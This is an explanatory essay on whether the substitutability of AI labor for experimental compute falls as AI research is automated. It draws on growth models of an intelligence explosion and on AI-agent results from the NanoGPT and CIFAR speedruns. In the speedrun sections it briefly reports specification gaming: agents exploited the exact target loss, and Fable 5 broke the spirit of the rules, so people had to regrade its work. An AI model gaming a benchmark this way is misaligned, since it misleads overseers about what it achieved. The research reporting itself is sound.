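# Why the substitutability of labor for compute in AI research might fall as research is automated

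## What the labor–compute elasticity is and what a fall would mean

AI research has two main inputs, cognitive labor and experimental compute. Cognitive labor is the thinking involved, such as choosing a question, designing a test, writing code and interpreting the result. People used to do all of this, but AI systems now do a growing part. Experimental compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. The labor–compute elasticity, written σ (sigma), measures how easily labor can substitute for compute.

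Economists have long used the same measure for workers and machines. It entered the debate about AI because AI could make cognitive labor vastly more plentiful while the stock of chips grows slowly. If more labor can make up for scarce experiments, a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software, with no added hardware. If it can't, compute becomes a bottleneck and more labor adds little. Forecasters usually treat σ as a constant, and some expect it to rise as labs learn to use AI researchers well, but it could also fall.

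Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn better if its learning rate (the size of the correction it makes after each batch of text) shrank more slowly during training, and there are twenty plausible schedules. With plenty of compute, the researcher trains a small model on each schedule and keeps the best. With little compute, the researcher instead spends a week working out which schedules are near-duplicates, reading the logs of old runs, catching a bug before it wastes a run, and stopping a losing run after a tenth of its length. Perhaps four full runs are now enough, in which case a week of labor has replaced sixteen runs' worth of compute. A second week of thought might save one more run and a third week none, because some runs are needed to find out which schedule works best. This shrinking return doesn't establish that the elasticity fell over those three weeks.

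Experiments account for a large part of AI companies' spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23% and 12% of their research and development compute budgets on final runs. A third use of compute is running AI systems that do research. This inference compute belongs with labor because it buys thinking. The share of compute used this way can change quickly. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of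 its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### The formula and its ceilings

The marginal product of labor is the extra research output from one more unit of labor, and likewise for compute. σ is defined exactly as the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor that goes with a 1% change in the ratio of labor's marginal product to compute's. If labor doubles while compute stays fixed, labor's marginal product falls relative to compute's, by a factor of 1.4 if σ is 2 and by a factor of 2.6 if σ is 0.71.

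Nearly everyone in this debate works with the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left[\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Y is the pace of AI software progress, K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ (rho) is another way to express σ. A negative ρ means σ is below 1. When ρ = 0, σ = 1 and the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

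Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used this formula to estimate how much faster AI software could improve if labor grew without limit and compute stayed fixed. Davidson weights the two inputs equally and sets K to 1. If today's labor is also 1, Y starts at 1 and every later value is a multiple of today's pace. When ρ is negative, L raised to the power ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, so labor's term drops out of the bracket and Y approaches a ceiling of 0.5 raised to the power 1/ρ. That ceiling is about 5.7 times today's pace at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2.

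| Labor (today = 1) | Pace at σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | Pace at σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Pace at σ = 1 (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| no limit | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, based the value 0.71 on an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. They concluded that a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson was told that economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2 to about 100. None of these estimates comes from AI research, and later ones from that field put the elasticity on both sides of 1.

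The ceiling also depends on the equal weights, more than Davidson allows. At ρ = −0.4, a weight of 0.3 on compute raises the ceiling to about 20, and a weight of 0.7 lowers it to 2.4. The "6 times" is best read as an illustration of how low a ceiling a modest-looking elasticity can impose.

### Why 1 is the dividing line

When labor doubles at σ = 0.71, there are twice as many hours of thought, but each is worth 2.6 times less relative to compute, so labor as a whole counts for less in the result than before. A second doubling reduces its share further. At σ = 2, each hour's relative value falls only by a factor of 1.4, so labor as a whole counts for more, and in the formula research could continue with no compute at all. At σ = 1, the two effects cancel. Labor and compute are complements when σ is below 1, which puts a ceiling on output if only labor grows, and substitutes when σ is above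 1, which removes that ceiling.

To see what this does to a feedback loop, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function inside an equation for the growth of algorithms:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of algorithms, and Ȧ is how fast it improves. F, the CES function, measures research effort, and the constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for people working in parallel and getting in each other's way. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in A takes more effort than the last. Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI arrives that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so L grows in proportion to A, while experimental compute stays fixed.

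Growth becomes explosive if the right-hand side rises faster than A, which happens when the total exponent on A exceeds 1. When σ is above 1, labor can substitute for compute well enough that F grows as fast as A, and the condition is φ + λ > 1. When σ equals 1, fixed compute slows the growth of F in proportion to compute's weight, and the condition tightens to φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. When σ is below 1, F levels off at a ceiling, so the feedback through labor adds nothing in the long run and the condition is φ > 1. With illustrative values of φ = 0.7, λ = 0.8 and equal weights, the exponents are 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7, so growth is explosive in the first two cases and slows down in the last. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible, since it would mean that a constant staff of human researchers could produce explosive growth without AI.

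Whether σ is above or below 1 determines the long-run outcome but has little bearing on the early years, when a lab at σ = 0.83 could still speed up many times over before the ceiling noticeably slowed it. The long-run result also depends on a fixed K meaning a fixed amount of experimentation, which Davidson disputes. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If both inputs to F grow in proportion to A, F does too, whatever σ is, and the condition relaxes to φ + λ > 1. Skeptics answer that the useful experiments are the ones close in size to the largest training runs, and that the compute they need doesn't fall relative to the frontier. Whitfill and Wu include this objection in a second version of their model, in which efficiency gains cancel out. Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have become much rarer over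 the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, and that algorithmic progress did not slow down.

All of this treats σ as a constant. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that it might change as the industry grows and AI takes over from people, and Whitfill agreed. He said that if σ falls over time, there may be "a foom for a bit" (foom is slang for runaway self-improvement) that fizzles out once σ drops below 1. In the example above, the exponent on A would start at 1.5 and end up at 0.7. The progress made before then would not be lost. If σ drops below 1 after a tenfold increase in labor at one lab and after a millionfold increase at another, self-improvement fizzles out at both, but the labs may have made very different amounts of progress by then, so when σ falls matters as much as whether it falls.

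### The case that the elasticity rises

The case for a rise starts from evidence about whole economies. Most studies put the elasticity between capital and labor below 1, yet many decades of steady growth with falling equipment prices seem to require an elasticity of exactly 1. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, proposed that both can be true because the lower elasticity applies in the short run and the elasticity of 1 in the long run. A production technique is an idea that suits a particular mix of inputs. When the mix changes, the old technique works poorly, so substitution is hard until people discover techniques that suit the new mix.

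In Jones's model, research draws techniques at random. Each technique has two parameters: a, the output it can get from a unit of labor, and b, the output it can get from a unit of capital. With L units of labor and K units of capital, a technique produces the smaller of aL and bK, so labor and capital can't substitute for each other within it. But if a and b follow Pareto distributions, in which very large values are rare but there is no upper limit, the best techniques together trace out a Cobb–Douglas function, and σ in the long run is 1. In a simulation with 300 draws, capital's share was 0.336, close to the predicted third.

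Davidson applies this to AI labs. Millions of AI researchers arriving at once would at first speed up research only a little, because labs organize their work around scarce thinking. The labs would then reorganize, and because the AI researchers doing this think fast, it could take days or weeks rather than the years or decades an economy takes. An outsider might therefore never see the low short-run elasticity.

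Davidson gives three further reasons for optimism. AI progress has several routes, such as extrapolating from small experiments, designing better ones, or building better software around existing models, and a lab will take whichever route compute constrains least. The estimates from manufacturing reflect more workers, while AI research would also get smarter and faster ones. Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, given how much unlimited thought could improve experimental design and every layer of the software. Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and he puts the chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year at 10 to 40%. He says that within this range of ρ the predictions hardly differ until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) already gives only a third of the pace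 that σ = 1 (ρ = 0) gives when labor has grown a thousandfold.

It is unclear how far Jones's result supports this. Jones finds that more time to adapt raises the elasticity. A lab whose labor keeps growing against fixed compute gets more time, but its mix of inputs also becomes more lopsided, which could make substitution harder even as time makes it easier. Which effect is larger depends on the techniques that remain to be found. In Jones's terms, b is now research output per unit of compute. If b has an upper limit, output can never exceed that limit times K, however much labor the lab has and however long it searches. The Pareto assumption rules out such a limit because it guarantees that some undiscovered method will always get more from each chip. That may be a fair assumption for an economy with centuries to search, but whether it holds for AI research is the point in dispute.

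The speed of adaptation is also uncertain. A lab probably has to try a new way of doing research to learn whether it works, and the trial uses compute, so fast thinking would shorten only part of the process.

Davidson also mentions a toy argument that infinitely many AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labor would replace compute completely. In practice, this would be a very wasteful way to use compute, because AI researchers themselves run on chips.

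### Three things that look like a fall

A lab might multiply its AI researchers by ten, then by ten again, and find that each round adds less than the one before. This could happen because labor has become less able to replace compute, which would be a fall in σ, but at least three other things would produce the same pattern with σ unchanged.

On an ordinary CES curve with σ below 1, the gains from adding labor shrink even though σ is constant. If ρ stays at −0.4, σ stays at 0.71. With compute fixed, the first tenfold increase in labor then multiplies output by about 2.4, the next by 1.6, and the one after that by 1.2. The percentage gain in output from 1% more labor starts at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.06 by the time labor has grown a thousandfold. That gain is also an elasticity, so its decline is easy to confuse with a fall in σ. When Cunningham and colleagues write that the elasticities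 in their model may fall over time, they mean the strengths of the links in the feedback loop, such as how much research effort responds to more capable AI. In their account, the substitutability of labor and compute determines how fast that response weakens, and a constant σ below 1 is enough to weaken it.

Their "growth spurts", which are temporary, self-reinforcing accelerations, can also occur without a change in σ. If training consists of two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, the spurt ends when the cost of that process reaches zero and the total cost has halved.

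Evidence for a real fall in σ therefore has to show returns shrinking faster than a constant σ predicts. This takes at least three successive increases in labor, and more if the measurements are noisy. Two aren't enough because the CES function has two unknowns, ρ and γ, and some pair of values will usually fit any two multipliers that a complementary technology is likely to produce.

Ideas getting harder to find can also be mistaken for a fall in σ. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each can happen only once. In Tadepalli's equation for progress, a parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, a tenfold improvement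 in the technology cuts its growth rate by a factor of about 3 if research effort stays the same. This lowers what a lab gains from an extra researcher and from an extra chip by the same proportion. The ratio of these marginal products, which σ concerns, therefore doesn't change.

A fall in σ is hardest to distinguish from a fall in the effectiveness of added labor, some of which comes from duplicated work. Tadepalli, like Whitfill and Wu, uses an exponent λ to account for duplication in parallel work, and applies it to research effort as a whole, so it again leaves σ unchanged. But duplication could also affect labor alone. Suppose effective labor grows as the square root of the number of AI researchers, because copies of one model keep having the same thoughts. At ρ = −0.4, the first tenfold increase in headcount then multiplies output by 1.7 instead of 2.4. Someone who measured labor by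 headcount would conclude that it substitutes poorly for compute, but the ceiling on output is still 5.7 times the starting level, and the lab is approaching it more slowly.

Limits on AI's abilities have a similar effect. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent, a system that works on a task over many steps, to a robot that helps pick apples. Once the robot has picked every apple it can reach, adding more robots of the same height doesn't help. If the tasks that agents can't do are left to people, people become the bottleneck. Tadepalli calculates how much this would limit research. Tadepalli's paper also uses the letter σ, but for substitution between research tasks, and by "compute" it means the chips that AI researchers run on. With half of all research tasks automated and Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, unlimited AI labor could raise research output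 to at most 5.9 times what the human staff would produce alone. This ceiling is almost the same as the one in Davidson's example, but it does not depend on experimental compute.

A lab could distinguish these cases by giving its researchers more compute and measuring how much output rises. With ρ = −0.4 again and a thousand times today's labor, doubling compute raises output by about 91% if all that labor is effective, because the lab is short of compute. If the thousand copies think so alike that they amount to one, the gain is only 38%. As a cheap approximation, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. They would prefer an experiment that gives teams random amounts of each, possibly using AI agents in place of staff to reduce the cost.

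σ itself might fall as AI takes over research, for three reasons. First, labor initially saves compute in easy ways, such as stopping hopeless runs early and catching bugs before launch. Once a lab has used these up, additional labor saves less and less compute. Second, some effects appear only in large models, so thinking more about small models can't replace the large runs needed to observe those effects. Third, AI researchers that think alike propose similar ideas, so the thousandth copy adds few new ways to avoid running an experiment.

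## AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The machine learning researcher Keller Jordan started it in May 2024. Contestants must use a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see during training, and 3.28 is roughly the level of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Contestants may change almost everything else, including the network's design, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of text), the training schedule and the low-level code that runs on the chips. All the code is public, so everyone can start from the current record.

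If the easy ways of making progress run out, this should be visible in the NanoGPT speedrun. The work resembles real research on training language models, and both people and AI agents have contributed to the same code. However, for most of the period discussed below, a training run took one to three minutes and cost around a dollar, whereas a test on a near-frontier model at a large lab can cost millions. If compute does hold back AI research, the speedrun is therefore one of the last places where the effect would be noticeable.

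### Seventy-seven records

In April 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, classified the first 77 speedrun records. Together, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher rated how non-obvious each idea was, with help from the coding agent Claude Code. Shallow changes include upgrading a software library or adjusting a single setting. Moderate ones take some expertise to adapt a known method, and deep ones are new or come from an unexpected field. METR reserved the top grade, breakthrough, for research that others adopted widely, such as Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the third record and that developers of much larger models now use.

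Shallow and moderate changes made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Because speedups multiply, this leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. On a logarithmic scale, the shallow and moderate changes were responsible for almost nine-tenths of the progress. Switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated, newly released tool for computing attention (the operation a language model uses to relate words to each other), took little thought, but it was the main reason one record made training 30% faster.

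The supply of ready-made improvements shrank. Of the first 20 records, only Muon was an invention, and the others imported or adapted existing techniques. Among the later records, a third were inventions. METR later estimated that an invented change takes about eight times as much work per 1% of speedup as an imported one. The easy gains that ran out came from a backlog of other people's published work, which had saved contestants both thinking and experiments.

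Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. Companies built all four agents specifically for research and optimization. Hiverge's agent improved how the eight chips share work. Intology's Locus merged two operations so that the chips no longer had to write intermediate results to memory. Aster improved how the code reads memory, and Dualverse AI's Station changed the learning-rate schedule and the length of the training texts. Based on the times in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), these records cut training time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, or just under 4% altogether.

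METR rated none of the four as deep. But a random handful of recent human records would have looked much the same, so this is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. The public record includes only the successes, and it isn't known how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

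### What 1% costs people and agents

To get around this, METR ran agents itself and published the results in July 2026. The study compares agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents would achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers all costs, including salaries or model fees and experiments.

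METR first estimated the cost of human progress on the speedrun. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records took them 142 hours in total, for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, and after a correction they came to about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

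This figure barely changed while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR had expected it to rise, as it would if ideas were getting harder to find, and doubts that it would stay flat over a wider range. The contributors said that good ideas become scarcer but their tools and intuitions improve, and that these effects roughly cancel. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

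METR then gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips, and a run could cost up to $10,000 and last five days. The agents logged their best time so far, which can be misleading because times and losses vary by chance. An agent that tries hundreds of useless changes sometimes gets lucky, so its best result improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly, just as it would with diminishing returns. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. After the reruns, no improvement remained for the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

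The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, so five days of work with 32 chips yielded about as much as one or two typical human records. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, but those ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the others exploited the exact target loss of 3.28, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was within a thousandth of it. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loader but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by recombining a few settings.

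The horizons are uncertain, partly because they depend on how much people need to spend for each 1% improvement. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if that figure is only $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. The agents also worked without people, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. Record 78 already contained improvements by earlier agents, which left fewer for METR's agents to find. METR also considers its harness (the software that lets a model run experiments and get the results) inefficient. The agents had constant access to the chips and used them heavily, so experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better harness to make the same speedup cheaper, but not to produce a much larger one.

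The two human contributors had 25 records between them and had each used $3,000–4,000 worth of chip time. If all their records took as long as the six they described, their time was worth about $90,000, so compute was less than a tenth of their total spending, compared with 70–90% for the agents. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Agents make thinking much cheaper relative to compute. If σ were above 1, a cost-minimizing lab would respond by using so much more thinking that compute's share of spending fell. Here, the share rose at least sevenfold, which suggests σ is below 1.

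But METR's agents were not trying to keep their costs low. They always had 32 chips available and little reason to leave them idle, while the two contributors mostly used a single chip, one paying out of pocket and the other relying largely on a sponsor. An agent with as few chips might have thought longer and run fewer tests. Even if the comparison were fair, it would give only one value of σ for the whole interval between human and agent prices, and at least two values are needed to show that σ falls.

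### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty had predicted this pattern, in which agents make fast progress and then stall. In their comparison of an agent to an apple-picking robot, the apples are improvements to an algorithm. A person can reach the whole tree but picks more slowly for the same money. The share of apples still on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

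Here λ is the share of apples the robot can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which a given amount of spending yields apples. The left-hand term represents the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the right-hand term represents the high apples, which only people can pick. Increasing x_A does not change the right-hand term.

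Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and works ten times as fast per dollar as a person (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000). The table shows the share of all apples picked at each budget.

| Budget | Agent only | Person only | Agent first, then person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% | 40% |
| $8,000 | 30% | 55% | 60% |

The agent starts out twice as productive as the person, but the person catches up at the expenditure horizon of about $3,400, when each has picked about 29% of the apples. A second $3,400 agent run adds only one percentage point, because almost no apples are left within the agent's reach. Spending the same amount on more of the person's time adds another 20 points. So even if one agent run is worth a week of a person's work, two runs may be worth less than two weeks.

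The lab should in fact stop the agent well before the horizon. The best moment to switch is when the next dollar would pick as many apples in a person's hands as in the agent's, which happens when the amount spent on the agent satisfies

$$e^{r_A x_A} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H} - 1\right)$$

With the numbers above, x_A is then about $1,350, and the last column of the table follows that rule. The agent's work saves the person some time, but progress then continues at the person's old proportional rate. Better agents would produce a series of jumps, and people would still determine the rate of progress between them.

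How much an agent achieves also depends on how much others have already improved the code. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a setup called autoresearch to let an agent improve nanochat, his training code for small language models. The agent ran five-minute tests on one H100 for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by around 11%. This is several times what Opus 4.8 achieved with 32 chips and more than twice the time. The two projects measure progress differently, but a likely reason for the gap is that dozens of contestants, some of them with agents, had already worked on the speedrun's code. Karpathy had tuned nanochat by hand but missed all of the roughly 20 changes the agent kept. Most were adjustments to settings, and Karpathy found the agents timid about open-ended ideas.

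The model fits METR's curves only loosely. It predicts that an agent's progress will level off completely. Progress did level off for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, at or near zero, while the newer AI models kept gaining about the same amount each time their spending doubled. Their returns per dollar still fell steeply, but they showed no sign of a hard limit by $10,000.

The equation's lack of a term for experiments matters more for σ. Cunningham and Shetty assume that progress comes from thinking alone, and mention scarce compute only as something they left out. Their model can therefore produce a plateau without a compute bottleneck, and under its assumptions the agent would stall just as early with ten times as many chips.

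### Low ceilings and lagging components

Agents might also stall because the part of the problem they are good at stops yielding gains. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why progress driven by AI could come in temporary spurts, one of which is that some algorithms are close to a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can be made at most twice as fast. Three of the four records credited at least partly to agents were for this kind of low-level work.

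The other reason is a lagging component, as in the earlier example of training that consists of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Since the costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency A depends on their efficiencies A₁ and A₂ as follows:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If A₁ stays at 1 while agents improve A₂, each further 1% improvement in A₂ raises A by less. The increase is 0.5% when A₂ is 1, since each process then accounts for half the cost, but only 0.09% when A₂ is 10 and 0.01% when it is 100. The first tenfold improvement in A₂ makes training 82% more efficient and the second only 9%, because nearly all the remaining cost is then in the process that the agents can't improve.

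The formula is a CES function with ρ = −1, so σ, the elasticity of substitution between its two components, stays at 0.5 throughout, even though a different elasticity falls here from 0.5 to 0.01.

Neither effect explains why METR's agents gained so little, because the speedrun as a whole was far from a limit. In October 2026, one record cut the time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds with a collection of changes, and the next, by Herman Brunborg, cut it to 6.7 seconds. This was a nearly 13-fold speedup within eight months from the point where METR's agents had started, while the best agent found a speedup of 1.5%.

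Brunborg achieved the speedup by using the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle. While the H100s train the model, the CPUs build a table of which words or word fragments follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps most with passages that appear too rarely for a small model to memorize, such as quotations and stock phrases. The method is probably less useful for a large model that has read far more text, so the speedup shouldn't be taken as a measure of progress at the frontier. But it shows that a very large gain was available while GPT-5.5 was trying its 650 variants.

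Brunborg's record also weakens METR's estimate of the cost of progress made by people, which relies on small, regular gains. METR warned that its method works poorly when progress is uneven. Brunborg's record cut the time by 83%, whereas no record between January 2025 and April 2026 had cut it by more than about 8%.

### What stronger models reached

Skeptics of the plateau can reply that agents keep improving. In the numerical example, an agent that can reach 60% of the apples can eventually pick twice as many as one that can reach 30%. METR makes a similar point in a review of ways to measure agents. Newer models reach the same results for less money, and they also achieve scores that older models could hardly have reached at any price.

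*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that the best reasoning models struggled to reproduce known NanoGPT speedrun records, even with detailed hints. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) covers a different track, where contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer, schedules, initial weights and related settings. In the spring of 2026, Prime Intellect let Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work on this track for two weeks. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, and Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, ahead of the human baseline of 2,990.

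Opus 4.7's first attempt ended at 3,100 steps and its second at 3,040. It reached 2,930 only after adopting new optimizer ideas that human contestants had published in the meantime. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method it kept using. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Agents in this period were good at combining and tuning what people had found, and each human discovery gave them more to work with. The apple-picking model leaves out this effect because it assumes that no new low apples grow.

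In August, Prime Intellect repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result by then was 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed in their best runs, using the step counts in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

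| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

Fable 5 doubled its first day's progress over the following week, so its progress did not stall after a few thousand dollars of spending. The figures are noisy because Prime Intellect ran most models at least three times and continued only promising runs, and some models had much more time than others. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed ahead when the company compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text generated.

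None of the 18 models invented a fundamentally new method. Nearly all of them found the same useful ideas, most of which resemble published ones, but the stronger models got more out of them. The stronger models repeated borderline tests before giving up on an idea, retried old failures after the training recipe had changed, and removed components that no longer helped. Once single changes had stopped working, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. The stronger models may therefore have improved mainly at making ideas work, since the weaker models also found many of these ideas but dropped them. Grok 4.5, for instance, lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs.

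Some of the newer models' lead could also come from memory. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name records from the main track when METR asked, and a model with a later training cutoff has had more chance to read about successful methods. METR's own runs started from record 78, and METR found no knowledge of later records in any of the models it tested. Prime Intellect's agents had no internet access, but they could still have used what they learned in training.

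A similar contest, to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible, gives a cleaner comparison between model generations. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post from July 2026, reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds with a budget of 100 million tokens. Fable 5 cut the time to 1.828 seconds, 7.6% faster, by shrinking the images. It also broke the spirit of the rules several times, sometimes unintentionally, and people had to regrade its work to identify the real speedup. The starting solution came from Hiverge, the company behind one of the agents with a NanoGPT record. If Hiverge's agent helped to find that solution too, a stronger model improved on code that an earlier agent had already worked on.

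### Whether σ fell

None of this shows that σ is falling. The most basic reason is that in the runs behind METR's curves, spending on model fees (labor) and chip time (compute) grows in roughly constant proportions, whereas σ describes what happens when the proportions change. In the CES function, doubling both labor and compute doubles research effort whether σ is 0.5 or 5. If an agent's second $5,000 buys less progress than its first, the cause must be something else, such as the agent's limits or a shortage of remaining ideas.

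Prime Intellect's comparison is more relevant to the question because it holds the number of experiments equal. Stronger models got further, so better thinking made up for some lack of compute, and the weaker models had not learned all they could from their experiments. We would expect this if the plateau is specific to a generation of agents. The comparison provides little evidence about what would happen with a thousand times as much labor of Fable 5's quality on the same eight chips.

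Noise could cause a real fall in σ on a problem like this. The number of runs needed to tell a real improvement from luck grows with the inverse square of its size. A speedup of 0.1% takes about 100 times as many runs to confirm as one of 1%, and ten of them are needed for the same progress, so each percent of progress takes about 1,000 times as much compute. Several of the changes METR's agents found gave speedups of only 0.1%. If the remaining improvements keep shrinking, test runs will make up more and more of the work, and an extra researcher will find it harder to avoid them.

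Better experimental design can reduce the compute needed to detect a small difference between recipes. In 42 of the roughly 100 runs in Prime Intellect's August study, the agent discovered that repeating a recipe with the same random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) produces much less variation than changing the seed. An agent that compares two recipes on a shared seed can therefore detect smaller differences with the same compute. This is a clear case of labor replacing compute, but a lab can switch to shared seeds only once, and afterward the inverse-square rule applies again from a lower level of noise.

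But the improvements don't have to keep shrinking. After more than a year in which most records were improvements of 1% or 2%, Brunborg found one of 83%, large enough to be obvious from a single run. Whether σ falls on the speedrun may depend on how often someone finds an improvement that large, and agents working alone have not yet found one.

A direct test would keep the number of chips fixed and vary only the labor. METR informally did the reverse when it moved its agents from one eight-chip machine to four such machines. The agents used their thinking budget about twice as fast and seemed slightly more ambitious, but METR does not report that they got further. A lab could run a proper test by putting 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies of an agent on the same eight chips, then repeating this with sixteen chips, for a total of 170 agent runs. In METR's study, the thinking in a full-length run cost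 about $1,000–3,000, so the test would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, plus the cost of the chips.

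## TasteVal and the limits of choosing experiments better

With a fixed stock of chips, more labor speeds up research only if it gets more progress out of each hour of compute. Labor can do this in several ways, and for some of them the largest possible compute saving is easy to calculate.

Suppose bugs ruin a quarter of a lab's runs. Catching every bug before launch would raise the number of useful runs by a third, which is the most that catching bugs can add. Now suppose a researcher compares twenty learning-rate schedules, as in the earlier example, and stops the nineteen losing runs after a tenth of their length. The comparison uses as much compute as 2.9 full runs instead of 20, a reduction by a factor of 6.9. Someone who recognized the losing runs instantly would still need one full run, so the reduction can't exceed a factor of 20. In practice it is smaller, because a model whose learning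 rate shrinks slowly often looks worse than the others until shortly before the end.

A lab can also make the code of its experiments faster. In *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude Mythos Preview sped up a small model's training code about 52-fold, compared with about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. They note that such figures depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The gains end once the code runs as fast as the chip allows.

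Reusing old results has no such clear limit, but results go out of date. A finding about last year's architecture may not hold for this year's. *Research is exploration*, a forum comment, describes researchers' judgment as also losing value as the frontier moves, and raises the question of how fast. If this happens quickly, even researchers with the best judgment need a steady supply of new experiments.

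The gains from choosing better experiments are the hardest to put a limit on. How many experiments a researcher needs to run depends on how well they can predict the results, from none if they can predict every result to all of them if they can predict nothing.

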